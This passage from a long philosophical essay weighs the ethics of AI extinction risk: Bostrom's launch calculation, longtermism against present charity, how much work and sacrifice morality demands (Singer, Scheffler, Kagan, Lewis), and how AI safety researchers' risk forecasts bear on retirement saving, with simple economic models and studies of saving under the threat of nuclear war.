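The gains might also go to very few people. Suppose that only one person in ten gets the 1,400 years and everyone else still has 40. The average after a successful launch is

0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years,

so launching raises average life expectancy at any risk up to 77%. But nine people in ten would run that risk for nothing. Some of them might even end up worse than dead, if whoever controlled the AI used it to keep them in servitude. Bostrom's calculation leaves that possibility out.

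In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the expected share of people who would die. On that reading, the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would find the certain killing monstrous. But it would leave survivors who could have children and rebuild, so anyone who cares at all about later generations has a reason to think the 97% chance of extinction is even worse.

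Bostrom has replied that deliberately killing some people may be morally different from letting technology develop, even if the numbers match. He adds that a risk shared by everyone is more equal than an arrangement in which some people are certain to die and others are certain to live long lives. The reply about killing is reasonable, but people who knowingly launch a system with a 97% chance of killing everyone are doing more than letting technology develop.

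He has also said that 97% is the risk below which launching raises life expectancy on his assumptions, not a risk he calls acceptable. He would not endorse a view that considers only existing people, although he thinks it may be part of a better view. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, but says his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility. Bostrom chose to publish the calculation for people alive now and postpone the one for everyone else, and policymakers may read only the first. That is a fair complaint about the paper's likely influence, but the arithmetic is still correct, and it shows that delay also harms people.

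### A malaria programme on each view

Suppose a donor has £700,000 that she hasn't promised to anyone. A malaria programme would use it to save 140 children over three years, at £5,000 each. She could spend it on AI safety research instead.

On Rawls's principle, she has no reason to pass over the children to make later generations richer. She could still decide that AI threatens institutions her generation ought to preserve, but his principle doesn't settle how much of her money should go to protecting them.

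A strong longtermist will give the children's lives full weight and still prefer the research, because 140 lives are few compared with the number at stake in the distant future. "Astronomical Waste" leads to the same choice. Southan's *Summary* (2022) of another paper by Mogensen notes that, under utilitarianism, improving the long-term future seems to take priority over any duty to help people who are badly off now. But the longtermist needs some reason to think the research will help. If the research is just as likely to speed up dangerous AI as to make AI safer, the donor has no longtermist reason to prefer it and should save the children.

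If Mogensen is right, the donor can agree that the research would do more good for the distant future and still do nothing wrong by giving to the malaria programme. But his argument doesn't exclude people alive now, so she would have to consider the danger to them. Even if she counted only them, the research would save more lives in expectation than the malaria programme if it lowered the chance of everyone's death by more than one in 57 million, though she probably can't tell whether it would.

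Floris's view supports saving the children over preventing an equally serious harm to people in the distant future. But the programme still has duties to later people. If it could save a little money by burying leftover insecticide where it would poison wells in a century, the donor should refuse, because later people's interest in safe water matters much more than the saving. His argument is awkward when applied to children born in the programme's third year, who are only expected persons on the day the donor gives. It would be strange to give a child lower priority because she is due to be born in 2028, and Floris is writing about the distant future.

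Bostrom's calculation for people alive now makes the malaria programme more valuable, because a child has to survive until superintelligence arrives to benefit from it. Suppose it arrives in ten years with a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of bringing the longer lives. A child saved today can then expect

10 + 0.5 × 1,400 = 710 years,

compared with about 60 in a world without AI. Without the longer lives she could still expect decades, like the girl in the earlier malaria example.

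## Deciding how much of one's life the collective stakes may claim

The donor with £700,000 was choosing between two ways of helping other people. She could also have bought a house. Similarly, someone who could work on AI safety might instead spend her evenings playing the cello or stay in a career she loves. Most people think a person may keep much of her money and time for herself even when others need it more. Philosophers have found this view hard to defend, and it is harder to defend when everyone's life may be at stake.

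### From the pond to the far future

In 1971, a civil war, a cyclone and long-standing poverty turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would have cost about £464 million, but the world had given £65 million. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries were wrong not to give far more. His example is a child drowning in a shallow pond. Anyone walking past ought to wade in and save the child, even though it will muddy their clothes. He bases this on the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.

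Singer denies that distance matters in itself, or that a person owes less because millions of others could help. Suppose £5 from everyone would be enough to help a group of refugees. Most people will give nothing, so someone who has given £5 can still prevent suffering by giving more. On Singer's principle, she should keep giving until another pound would cause her family as much suffering as it would spare the refugees. He accepts that people ought to work full time to relieve great suffering, though he allows that those who wear themselves out will achieve less.

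Critics of utilitarianism usually object that morality cannot demand so much. Mogensen argues in *Moral demands and the far future* that both utilitarians and their critics have wrongly assumed the sacrifice would be for the world's poor. If a billion people are alive at any time over the next billion years, about 10,000 trillion people have yet to live, so a utilitarian, like a strong longtermist, should put the far future ahead of present poverty.

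This weakens some familiar defences of utilitarianism. Elizabeth Ashford blames its heavy demands on the state of the world, which she calls a constant emergency. If nobody were starving, the theory would leave people free to live their own lives. Mogensen answers with a simple economic model in which everyone in a generation is equally rich. Savings earn 4%, there is a 0.1% chance of extinction in each period, and a 10% rise in consumption is equally good for rich and poor. To do the most good for all generations together, people would have to save

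(4% − 0.1%) ÷ 4% = 97.5%

of everything they produce. Nobody in this world is in an emergency, yet utilitarianism takes nearly all they have. Mogensen admits that the model is crude, but even a more realistic one put the figure as high as 50%.

David Sobel defends utilitarianism by pointing out that theories which let the rich keep their money are demanding too, because they require the poor to put up with hunger and disease. Mogensen replies that a utilitarian who works for the far future also leaves the poor without help. Most of the future people who benefit could not have complained if the utilitarian had acted otherwise, because they would never have existed (the non-identity problem). Mogensen therefore finds utilitarianism less plausible. But Sobel's point regains some of its force when the danger is AI. A catastrophe in 2035 would kill people who are already alive, and a theory that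 lets everyone else carry on as usual requires them to bear that risk.

### Williams's objection and Scheffler's rule

Bernard Williams's complaint about utilitarianism is only partly that it asks for too much. In his best-known example, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, hears of a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and the weapons will advance faster. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thinks this treats George's convictions as one more item in the calculation, when they are what he lives by, and so attacks his *integrity*, the connection between what a person does and what she cares about. (Some AI safety researchers face George's choice when an AI company offers them a job.)

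The same worry applies to ground projects. A composer who must drop her music whenever a calculation favours something else can't be devoted to it in the way that made it worth living for. Even if the calculation always favoured music, her commitment to it would still depend on the result.

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, tries to answer this objection with a prerogative. He first considers giving each person a protected zone, such as half her time, in which she could do anything. Under such a rule, someone who worked on AI safety from Monday to Friday would be permitted to let a child drown on Saturday. Scheffler rejects the idea because it would make each person a perfect consequentialist for half her life and a perfect egoist for the other half.

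Scheffler proposes instead that people may give their own interests extra weight all the time. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, restates the rule more clearly. A person may do something other than the best act if

loss to others ≤ *M* × gain to herself,

where *M* is the extra weight. If *M* is 1, the rule is ordinary consequentialism, and as *M* grows without limit it becomes egoism. Nobody has to use the prerogative, so a person who prefers to make the sacrifice may always do so.

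Suppose a stranger with 40 years left to live, or about 350,000 hours, will die unless someone helps. If *M* is 100, a person must give up to 3,500 of her own hours to save him, which is nearly two years of full-time work. If *M* is 1,000, she must give up to 350 hours. Both answers are at least worth discussing.

### What an hour off costs

Now suppose that a researcher will work 80,000 hours on AI safety over her career, and that this will lower the risk of human extinction by one in a hundred million. Counting only people alive now, that is 80 expected lives, as in the charity director's estimate. Each hour of work therefore saves a thousandth of a life, and if the average person has 40 years left, an hour off costs other people

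350,000 ÷ 1,000 = 350 hours of life.

If an hour's rest is worth one hour of life to her, resting is impermissible when *M* = 100 but permissible when *M* = 1,000. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

| Cut in extinction risk | Who counts | Others' loss from an hour off | *M* = 100 | *M* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | People alive now | 35 hours | Allowed | Allowed |
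| One in a hundred million | People alive now | 350 hours | Forbidden | Allowed |
| One in a hundred million | Future people too, with a 1% extinction risk each century | 35,000 hours | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| One in a hundred million | Mogensen's 10,000 trillion future people | 440 million hours | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Like the director, the researcher can only guess which estimate is right, and if *M* is 100, her right to a free evening depends on that guess.

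Hours off also differ in value. An hour at her father's deathbed could easily be worth more to her than 3.5 ordinary hours, in which case even *M* = 100 would allow it. If an hour of television is only a little better for her than an hour of work, the gain might be a quarter of an hour, and *M* = 1,000 would forbid it. Scheffler's rule does rather well here because it protects what matters most to her. But someone who had to assess every evening this way would have little of the integrity that Williams wanted to protect.

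The rule fails completely once future generations are counted. *M* would have to be about 440 million to permit the ordinary hour off in the last row, but an *M* that large would also permit a person to let the stranger die rather than lose three seconds of her own time. Mogensen gives a more extreme case, using forecasts in which people settle other star systems. *M* might then have to exceed 10²⁰ to permit someone to refuse to die for a barely perceptible cut in the risk. With that *M*, she could also refuse a danger far smaller than that of driving to the supermarket, even if accepting it would certainly save billions of people.

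Scheffler leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never demand them, however much others stand to lose. Such a limit would hold no matter how many future people were at stake. It would also mean that a person had no duty to die even to save everyone else, which many people will find hard to believe. *M* also need not be constant. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) proposes a prerogative in which the sacrifice a person owes does not rise in proportion to the good it would do. Suppose she owes an hour a week for each tenfold increase in the lives at stake. She would owe two hours for about 100 lives and eight for 100 million. That sounds livable, but she would not owe a ninth hour even if eight hours would save none of the 100 million and nine would certainly save them all.

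### A cap, a fair share, or no limit at all

Garrett Cullity judges how much a person must help others by considering what she has given up in total, as well as what she would give up with the next gift. On a simple version, the researcher might owe a tenth of her working life, or 8,000 hours, and owe nothing more after that. This cap doesn't depend on how many people need help, so large numbers of future people wouldn't raise it. But Sterri and Moen (2020), in *The ethics of emergencies*, point out that someone who has already given a great deal to charity must still pull a drowning child out of a pond. A cap is therefore more convincing as a limit on regular giving and work than as a limit on all the help a person owes.

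According to Mogensen, Liam Murphy thinks nobody has to sacrifice so much that she ends up worse off than she would be if everyone did their part from now on. Suppose AI safety could use a million people full time, and two billion adults could contribute time or money. Each would owe one two-thousandth of a career, or 40 hours over a lifetime.

Singer's reply to the £5 argument applies here too. If two children are drowning and the only other passer-by walks away, a person who has saved one child can't leave the second on the grounds that the second was someone else's share. Murphy answers that the duty still belongs to the person who refused it, which is a good reason to blame that person but doesn't help the child.

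Mogensen also argues that asking people to do only their fair share barely limits what they owe to the far future. Savings do more good if later generations keep investing them, and preventing extinction is worth more if later generations will be careful too, so the more everyone else complies, the more each person's sacrifice achieves. This seems right for work on the future as a whole but less convincing for AI safety alone, since the millionth researcher would probably add much less than the hundredth. However, people who were no longer useful there could work on preventing pandemics or nuclear war.

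Frowe, in *Help!*, denies that prerogatives explain why the duty to rescue has limits. She bases those limits on how far people have a duty to use themselves as a means of benefiting others. On a view like hers, the researcher who keeps her Sunday for herself can ask whether other people are entitled to use her for their benefit, without having to claim that her Sunday matters 350 times as much as a stranger's.

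Kagan doubts that anyone has justified a limit on how much morality can demand. People want to believe that large sacrifices are optional and small ones are required, and he thinks the usual arguments support one of these beliefs by giving up the other. If a person's own reasons outweigh the good of others, it is hard to see why she may still make a large sacrifice. But if the two can't be compared, it is hard to see why she must save a life even when she would lose nothing by doing so.

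He also objects to Scheffler's rule in particular because it permits people to do harm as well as to allow it. If *M* is large enough to let someone keep $10,000 that could save a stranger, it seems to let him kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000. For a more realistic case, suppose an engineer is offered a job at a careless AI company, where her work would raise the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million. That is 80 expected deaths, or 3,200 lost years of life. With *M* at 1,000, the rule lets her take the job if it is worth as much to her as 3.2 extra years of life.

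Scheffler replies that the nephew's two choices don't require equal sacrifices. Killing the uncle would bring fear, guilt and perhaps prison, so he loses little by giving up that $10,000. But the engineer wouldn't face prison and might not feel guilty. Scheffler also considers adding a ban on harming others for one's own ends when the overall result is worse, and any rule people apply to AI seems to need such a ban. The permission to rest would then not extend to building something dangerous.

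Kagan's wider complaint is that Scheffler never shows why a moral theory should free people to favour their own projects. The fact that people care about their projects out of proportion doesn't by itself make it right to act that way. Kagan concludes that if nobody can find a better reason, we may be mistaken in believing that consequentialism demands too much. He mentions one possible reason himself. Commitments and close relationships are valuable and might not survive if morality gave them no independence. This seems a good reason, since someone who would abandon a friend whenever the calculation favoured it is not much of a friend. But it protects close relationships, such as a marriage, better than it protects extra leisure, such as a third evening of television. Still, most people are more certain that a father may read to his daughter tonight than of any principle that would forbid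 it.

### An emergency that lasts for years

People accept demands in emergencies that they would refuse on an ordinary day. Sterri and Moen ask why someone must ruin $3,000 worth of clothes and electronics to save a child from a pond, when few people think she must send $3,000 to a malaria charity that would also save a child. They answer that emergency norms work like informal insurance. Each person is ready to stop what they are doing and help when somebody nearby is choking or drowning, and in return can expect the same help.

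Insurance is worthwhile only for needs that are serious, rare and unexpected. Nobody insures against a dirty car, because everybody would be paying for car washes all the time. Emergency norms work like insurance, so they can demand a great deal at once but nothing on most days. Sterri and Moen describe a man who has put his life savings into an uninsured Bugatti and can save a trapped child only by diverting a runaway trolley into the car. They think he should divert it.

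The AI transition fits this model badly for most people. It is serious and will happen at most once, but forecasters have been warning about it for years and no passer-by can end the danger by intervening. The engineer who could stop a dangerous release on the morning of her friend's wedding faced a real emergency, but a schoolteacher who reads the forecasts does not.

The wait for the transition may also be very long. At a constant hazard rate of 11% a year, it averages nine years, and at 2% it averages fifty. At the higher rate, a researcher who puts off seeing her friends until the transition comes should expect to wait nine years, and if it hasn't come after five, she should expect to wait nine more.

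Emergency duties could still last for years if enough people shared them. Suppose that a rule would cost everyone the equivalent of one year of life, and that if everyone followed it, the risk of extinction would fall by five percentage points. A person with 40 years left would gain

0.05 × 40 = 2 years

on average, so the rule would be a good bargain for her. It would be a bad one if it cost three years, or if hardly anyone else followed it. Someone who gives up everything alone is paying the premium for a scheme that nobody has joined, though she may still be doing something admirable.

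Sterri and Moen mention another problem with generous insurance, *moral hazard*: people take less care when others cover their losses. If AI companies could count on the public to drop everything and deal with any danger they created, they would have less reason to avoid creating it.

### Lewis in 1939

C. S. Lewis (1939) asked a similar question in *Learning in War-Time*, a sermon to Oxford students a few weeks into the Second World War. How could they study literature or chemistry, with little chance of finishing, while their friends were dying and the freedom of Europe was at stake?

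He answered first that life has never been normal. There has always been some danger or injustice that seemed a good reason to put off learning, and if people had waited until they were safe, they would never have begun. This argument doesn't depend on religious belief, and it shows that a crisis alone is not enough reason to stop studying. But it can't show that every crisis deserves the same response, since a student who could have ended the war by leaving the library should have left.

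Lewis, who had fought in the First World War, also observed that people cannot give their whole minds to a cause. The nearer he got to the front, the less anyone spoke about the war. He said that people who give up good books end up reading bad ones. This point doesn't depend on theology either, and it applies easily to AI. A researcher who gives up novels because of AI may well spend the time scrolling through AI news.

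Lewis then compared the war to saving people from drowning. A man may have a duty to die in a rescue, but if he thought about nothing else, and wanted everyone to stop everything until they had learned to swim, he would be a monomaniac. Lewis called such rescue a duty "worth dying for, but not worth living for", because a person belongs to God and so can't belong entirely to a nation or a party. That reason fails if there is no God, but a secular reader could argue instead that rescuing people is important largely because of the lives they go on to lead, which include music and dinner with friends. This explains why it would be absurd for everyone to do nothing but rescue people forever, but it doesn't show that it would be wrong for one generation to do so for ten years.

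Lewis's positive case for scholarship depends most on his faith. He held that God gives nobody an appetite without a purpose, so the desire for knowledge must have a proper use. He also held that Beethoven's work and a cleaner's have the same spiritual worth if they offer it to God. He thought a person's talents and circumstances usually show which work they should do. The students' parents had sent them to Oxford and their country had let them stay, which he took as evidence that they belonged there.

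The remark about their country matters even to an unbeliever. The state was deciding whom to call up, and Lewis believed that taking part in the war was a duty. A student left at Oxford therefore had some reason to think that others were doing the fighting. Nobody calls people up to work on AI safety, so a person who stays with medieval history has to judge for herself whether she is needed elsewhere.

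Lewis ended with advice about excitement, frustration and fear. He said that people who wait for the excitement to pass achieve little, because favourable conditions never come. He told students frustrated that they might not finish their work that nobody does, since a scholar is still a beginner after even the longest life. Neither point depends on religion, although he also told them to leave the future in God's hands. His answer to fear is less helpful with AI. He said war doesn't increase the number of deaths, since everyone dies anyway. Human extinction would also bring those deaths forward, but it would prevent anyone else from being born.

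### What long hours produce

Even someone who accepts Singer's argument has to ask how many hours of work are useful. People in British munitions factories worked between 60 and 100 hours a week during the First World War. Government Executive's *You Really Can Work Longer Hours Without Killing Your Productivity* (2014) reports that in 1916 an official committee seeking to make the factories more efficient thought these hours excessive.

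In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, the economist John Pencavel (2014) reexamined observations of these workers, most of them women. Their output rose in proportion to their hours up to a threshold, above which each extra hour added less. According to soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*, the threshold was 49 hours a week and output peaked at about 63. A 70-hour week produced roughly as much as a 56-hour one. The peak is uncertain because there were only 122 observations, few of them of very long weeks.

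*Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016) examines whether long hours in one week also affect work in the next. Pencavel hypothesizes that people who don't have time to recover start the following week tired and do worse work.

Scheffler's rule can be applied to these figures to find how long the researcher must work. Suppose that an extra hour is fully productive at 49 hours a week, and that its value falls steadily to nothing at 63. The fourteen hours in between then produce only as much as seven fully productive ones. If a fully productive hour of her work is worth 350 hours of life to others, an extra hour is worth only 100 once she has worked 59. She may therefore go home at that point if she may give her own life 100 times its ordinary weight (*M* = 100). With *M* at 1,000, she may go home whenever she likes. Under consequentialism with no prerogative,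 she would have to work almost 63 hours, about four more than with *M* at 100.

The calculation treats each free hour as equally valuable to her, but someone with hardly any free time would value another hour more, which would let her stop earlier. The effects of fatigue are also harder to measure in a research laboratory than in a shell factory, where inspectors can count the shells. A tired researcher may spend a month on a bad idea without noticing. Her best week might be much shorter than 63 hours, and we can't work out its length from a study of munitions workers.

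Most accounts of burnout among people who worry about AI are personal essays, which can't show how common burnout is. *Dying with Whimsy*, whose author expects AI to transform the world within one to four years, describes feeling guilty about possibly being burnt out. It advises taking that possibility seriously and having a real break, partly because other people are doing their own work too. This advice is sensible, and the guilt suggests one reason people who worry about AI may rest too late.

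### Two reasons to rest

One reason for the researcher to take Sunday off is that she will work better on Monday. Singer gives this kind of reason when he makes allowance for overwork, as does Sidgwick when he observes that most people put their full energy only into what serves their own interests. Scheffler points out that such arguments leave the duty to do the most good unchanged. The other reason is that the Sunday is hers, and she may spend it with her sister even if doing so doesn't improve her work on Monday.

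If a harmless pill removed all tiredness, someone whose free time was justified only by its benefit to her work would have to take the pill and return to her desk. A person who may go to her sister's birthday party instead must have some other justification for her free time.

Sarah, who writes the newsletter *Longer Ramblings*, thinks people trying to reduce AI risk should work in what she calls the Fast World, where everything may change within a few years, but shouldn't live there. One of her reasons is that being happy for a friend who gets engaged means looking forward to decades of marriage. She also dislikes the pity that people who expect such change can feel for strangers making ten-year plans, and she prefers slow Sundays with coffee in bed.

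She calls this denial and says she wants to delude herself thoroughly, but she may not need to. Someone can hope for a long marriage without believing it is certain. If the yearly chance of a transition is 11%, there is a 31% chance of ten years without one, and if the yearly chance is 2%, there is an 82% chance. Many marriages would also survive a transition.

A person who justifies rest by its benefit to her work can excuse a month in Greece as an investment, and nobody can prove her wrong. An employer can use the same argument to allow her only as much rest as maximizes her output. If she falls ill and no amount of rest will make her productive again, she has no claim to rest under this argument. Thinking of rest this way can also spoil it, since a friend may not like learning that she had dinner with him to recover for work.

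A person who says her time is her own may be avoiding the question of whether she could help at all. She may refuse something tiny, such as a phone call to report a dangerous fault, as if it would take up her whole life. She may also forget that she has already committed some of her time to others. Scheffler suggests that someone who makes a promise ordinarily loses the right to put her own interests ahead of those of the person she promised. A surgeon is free to spend August sailing, but her right to a life of her own doesn't entitle her to leave halfway through an operation.

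Both excuses are easiest to make late on a Friday, when the researcher is tired and has just read an alarming forecast or received a tempting invitation. In a calmer month, she could decide to work 45 hours a week and agree with her colleagues on which events would justify calling her in on a Sunday. A dangerous release planned for Monday would justify it, but another worrying forecast would not.

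## Saving, studying and having children when the future is uncertain

A researcher who has decided how many hours to give to AI safety still has to decide whether to pay into a pension, and perhaps whether to finish a degree or have a child. These are mainly questions of prudence, but they become moral questions when someone else will suffer the consequences of a mistake.

### What six researchers do with their money

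In November 2026, Business Insider reported how likely six AI safety researchers thought a catastrophe was and how they were saving. The answers below are as retold in *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Ημέρα.

| Researcher | Risk from AI | Saving for retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless development changes radically | Pays in as much as he can |
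| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Plans much as he would anyway |
| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time on it |
| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Has paid nothing in for about ten years |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction in the coming decades | Saves more because of AI |
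| Andreas Kirsch, formerly Google DeepMind | Extinction possible, and a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without precautions | Has changed nothing |

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz plans for retirement and Soares doesn't, yet their forecasts are close. If Soares's risk is exactly 50% for this decade and the same for the next, there is a 25% chance of reaching 2046 without extinction. If all of Mowshowitz's 70% falls within those twenty years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 30%. That five-point difference can't explain their opposite choices. Mowshowitz also says that planning gives him and his family security, a benefit he gets now, whatever happens in 2046. Krueger has no children, and he has turned down large sums from technology companies to work on AI risk.

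Gleave saves more because he fears that AI will take away his income. About half his portfolio is in global index funds, and he also holds shares in companies that make chips or run data centres for AI. If AI disappoints, he expects to lose money on those shares but to have many years of paid work in which to make up the loss.

Six people are too few to show how the whole field behaves, and the Indian newspaper Mint repeats Business Insider's warning against treating their choices as advice.

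### Soares and Musk

"I just don't expect the world to be around," Soares said in 2025, according to Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*. Elon Musk, by contrast, advises people not to save because he expects abundance. In January 2026 he predicted that everyone would have an income on which "you can have whatever you want", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*.

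Except on the pension, their reasons lead to different decisions. Anyone who agrees with Soares should spend or give away money soon and try to prevent the catastrophe. In Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, Soares says that the catastrophe isn't inevitable and that he does everything he can to stop it. Anyone who agrees with Musk doesn't need to hurry. A trip to Japan that costs £4,000 today might cost almost nothing in 2040, so the only trips worth paying for now are those that can't wait, such as one with a father who is 85.

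A person who doesn't save will be fine if either man is right, but could be in trouble in the other outcomes, to which the school charity's board gave a 75% chance. RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that if "any" of his predictions are true, saving will be irrelevant. But one of his predictions is that AI will surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and that could happen while the owners of the machines keep the proceeds. AI might also fall short of expectations. A column at Advisor Perspectives (2026) describes a future in which the data centres don't pay for themselves, share prices stay low for years, and governments collect too little tax to meet their pension promises easily. People would then need their savings more than usual, though those might have shrunk too.

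If Musk is wrong, most people who follow his advice could be poor in old age, but he is the richest man in the world and will not be. Soares at least bears his own risk, having stopped paying into his retirement savings when he moved to full-time AI safety research, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*. Someone who gave up contributions of $10,000 a year when he did would have missed out on about $126,000 by now, assuming a 5% return. That doesn't refute his forecast, which is mostly about years still to come.

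### How much less to save

In 2025 an effective altruist proposed that people estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise save. At a 50% chance, a person who would have saved £400 a month would save £200. The proposer suspected that the right amount was somewhat higher, and made exceptions for people whose jobs are about to disappear and people whose employers match their contributions generously.

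A model with two periods, working life and retirement, provides a test. Suppose that a woman earns 1, saves a share *s* and spends the rest now. She will have no other income in retirement, her savings earn no interest, and *q* is the chance that they will be of any use to her. Suppose also that an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much, which is the case of *θ* = 1 in Ramsey's formula. Economists call this logarithmic utility, and she chooses *s* to make the following as large as possible:

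ln(1 − *s*) + *q* × ln(*s*).

The last pound she spends now is worth 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) to her, and the last pound she saves is worth *q* ÷ *s*. If one were worth more than the other, she could gain by moving a pound, so at the best split they are equal:

1 ÷ (1 − *s*) = *q* ÷ *s*, which gives *s* = *q* ÷ (1 + *q*).

If her savings are certain to be useful, she should save 50%. If *q* is 0.5, she should save 33%, and if it is 0.2, she should save 17%. The rule gives 25% and 10%, which are too low because having less saved makes each saved pound more valuable in the futures where she needs it.

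If extra money loses value faster, she should cut her saving by less. With *θ* = 2, the condition becomes

1 ÷ (1 − *s*)² = *q* ÷ *s*², which gives *s* = √*q* ÷ (1 + √*q*),

or 41% when *q* is 0.5 and 31% when it is 0.2.

Few people save half their income. The same reasoning works for someone who would normally save 15%, perhaps because she expects a short retirement.

| Normal saving | Chance savings are useful | The rule | *θ* = 1 | *θ* = 2 |
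|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 41% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 10% | 17% | 31% |
| 15% | 0.5 | 7.5% | 8.1% | 11.1% |
| 15% | 0.2 | 3% | 3.4% | 7.3% |

The rule is close enough for a modest saver with *θ* = 1, but at *θ* = 2 it gives less than half the right amount in the last row.

A more serious fault is that the rule uses the chance of no transition instead of the chance that the saver's money will be useful. The board gave 55% to no transition but 75% to the three outcomes in which people live on what they earn or own. A person who normally saves 15% would save about 8% under the rule and 12% under the model with *θ* at 1. She would save about the same if she used only the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, which he calls a gut feeling. IBTimes UK gives it as a 10% to 20% risk of extinction over a few decades. Most people who worry about AI therefore have little reason to change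 their pension contributions by much.

The model gives less support to Yampolskiy's argument. He says that a 0.1% chance of survival is enough reason to save, because he wouldn't want to be poor if he survived. But if *q* were 0.001, someone who normally saved 15% should save about 0.6%, even with *θ* at 2. There are better reasons for him to save. His 99.9% estimate covers a whole century, so he could retire long before any catastrophe, and he is well off enough that he would hardly miss the money.

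A young person can also adjust later, but waiting is expensive. At a 5% return, £1,000 saved at 30 becomes about £5,500 at 65, while the same sum saved at 50 becomes about £2,100.

### Reasons to save more

The two-period model assumes that AI can only make savings useless. It might also take away wages long before retirement. Suppose that a worker has two equal halves of her career left and expects to earn 100 in each. With *θ* at 1 and no interest, she has no reason to move money from one half to the other. Now give her the board's probabilities: a 55% chance that work continues, a 20% chance that she loses her wages and nobody supports her, and a 25% chance that money is useless. She should save the amount *s* that makes this as large as possible:

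ln(100 − *s*) + 0.55 × ln(100 + *s*) + 0.2 × ln(*s*).

She should save about 23. Under the 2025 rule, she would save nothing, because 55% of zero is zero. If she could count on 20 from the state after losing her job, she should still save about 11.

Caleb Maresca, who raised the prospect of mass job loss with the lung biologist, has modelled a stronger version of this motive. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives, and that the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of that control is proportional to

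(its wealth ÷ average wealth)^*λ*.

If *λ* is 0, every household gets an equal share, whatever its wealth. If *λ* is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more. If *λ* is 4, it gets 46% more.

With *λ* at 1, households in the model start by saving about 80% of the economy's output. With *λ* at 0, they use up capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be much richer later. Maresca calls the 80% extreme and says that obstacles he left out, such as limits on borrowing, would moderate it. He also leaves out catastrophe, which would make saving less attractive.

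The households gain nothing from this saving, because they start out equally rich and save equally, so their shares stay equal. They also all consume less than they would have liked. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. A government could remove the dilemma by promising everyone an equal share in advance, which would make *λ* zero.

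Maresca thinks *λ* may well be greater than 1, but a high *λ* gives people who aren't rich less reason to save. At *λ* = 4, a household with a tenth of average wealth would get one ten-thousandth of what an average household gets. Doubling its wealth would raise that to sixteen ten-thousandths, which is still almost nothing. Such a household has good reason to save to cover a few years without wages, but it can't hope to buy a meaningful share of the machines.

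Where to keep the money depends on when a person may need it. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* reported in 2023 that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was not paying into a 401(k), an American workplace pension, because he wanted money he could reach in a disaster. That is a reason to save in an ordinary account unless an employer matches contributions generously. Someone who withdraws early usually pays a 10% penalty as well as income tax. But if her employer matched her contributions dollar for dollar, and the match is hers to keep, she still has $1.80 for every dollar she put in, after the penalty and before income tax.

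For many people, saving for emergencies is a more immediate problem than saving for retirement. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had three months' expenses saved for an emergency. An emergency fund may be useful next year, so even a forecast of catastrophe in 2035 is a poor reason to go without one.

### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

People have faced a similar choice before. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, tested whether Americans in the decades after the Second World War saved less when nuclear war seemed more likely. He added a measure of the threat to a standard economic equation for saving. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* move closer to midnight when they think the danger has grown. Another was the amount of press coverage of nuclear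 war. On every measure he tried, private saving was substantially lower when the threat was greater, and the results were statistically significant.

Slemrod did not consider the evidence conclusive. The clock reflects the opinion of a few editors, who may have been more or less worried than the families deciding whether to save. He also studied only one country, and although he allowed for the usual influences on saving, something he had not measured could have changed in the same years and produced the same pattern.

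Later studies used people's own reported fears of war. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) compared 19 countries between 1981 and 1984. The private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was ten points higher. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving, even after allowing for many differences in their circumstances and psychology.

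The effect seems too large. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans thought a world war within ten years was at least 50% likely. By 1989, only 29% did. If the relationship found between countries also held over time, this 23-point fall would have raised private saving by about 9 percentage points, but Americans saved a smaller share of their income at the end of the decade than in 1983.

The studies make it plausible that fear of catastrophe discourages saving, though probably by less than Slemrod estimated. Gleave, however, fears catastrophe and saves more. The studies are a poor guide to how people will react to AI, because nuclear war offered no prospect of abundance and few people expected to survive it but lose their jobs.

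### When imprudence wrongs someone else

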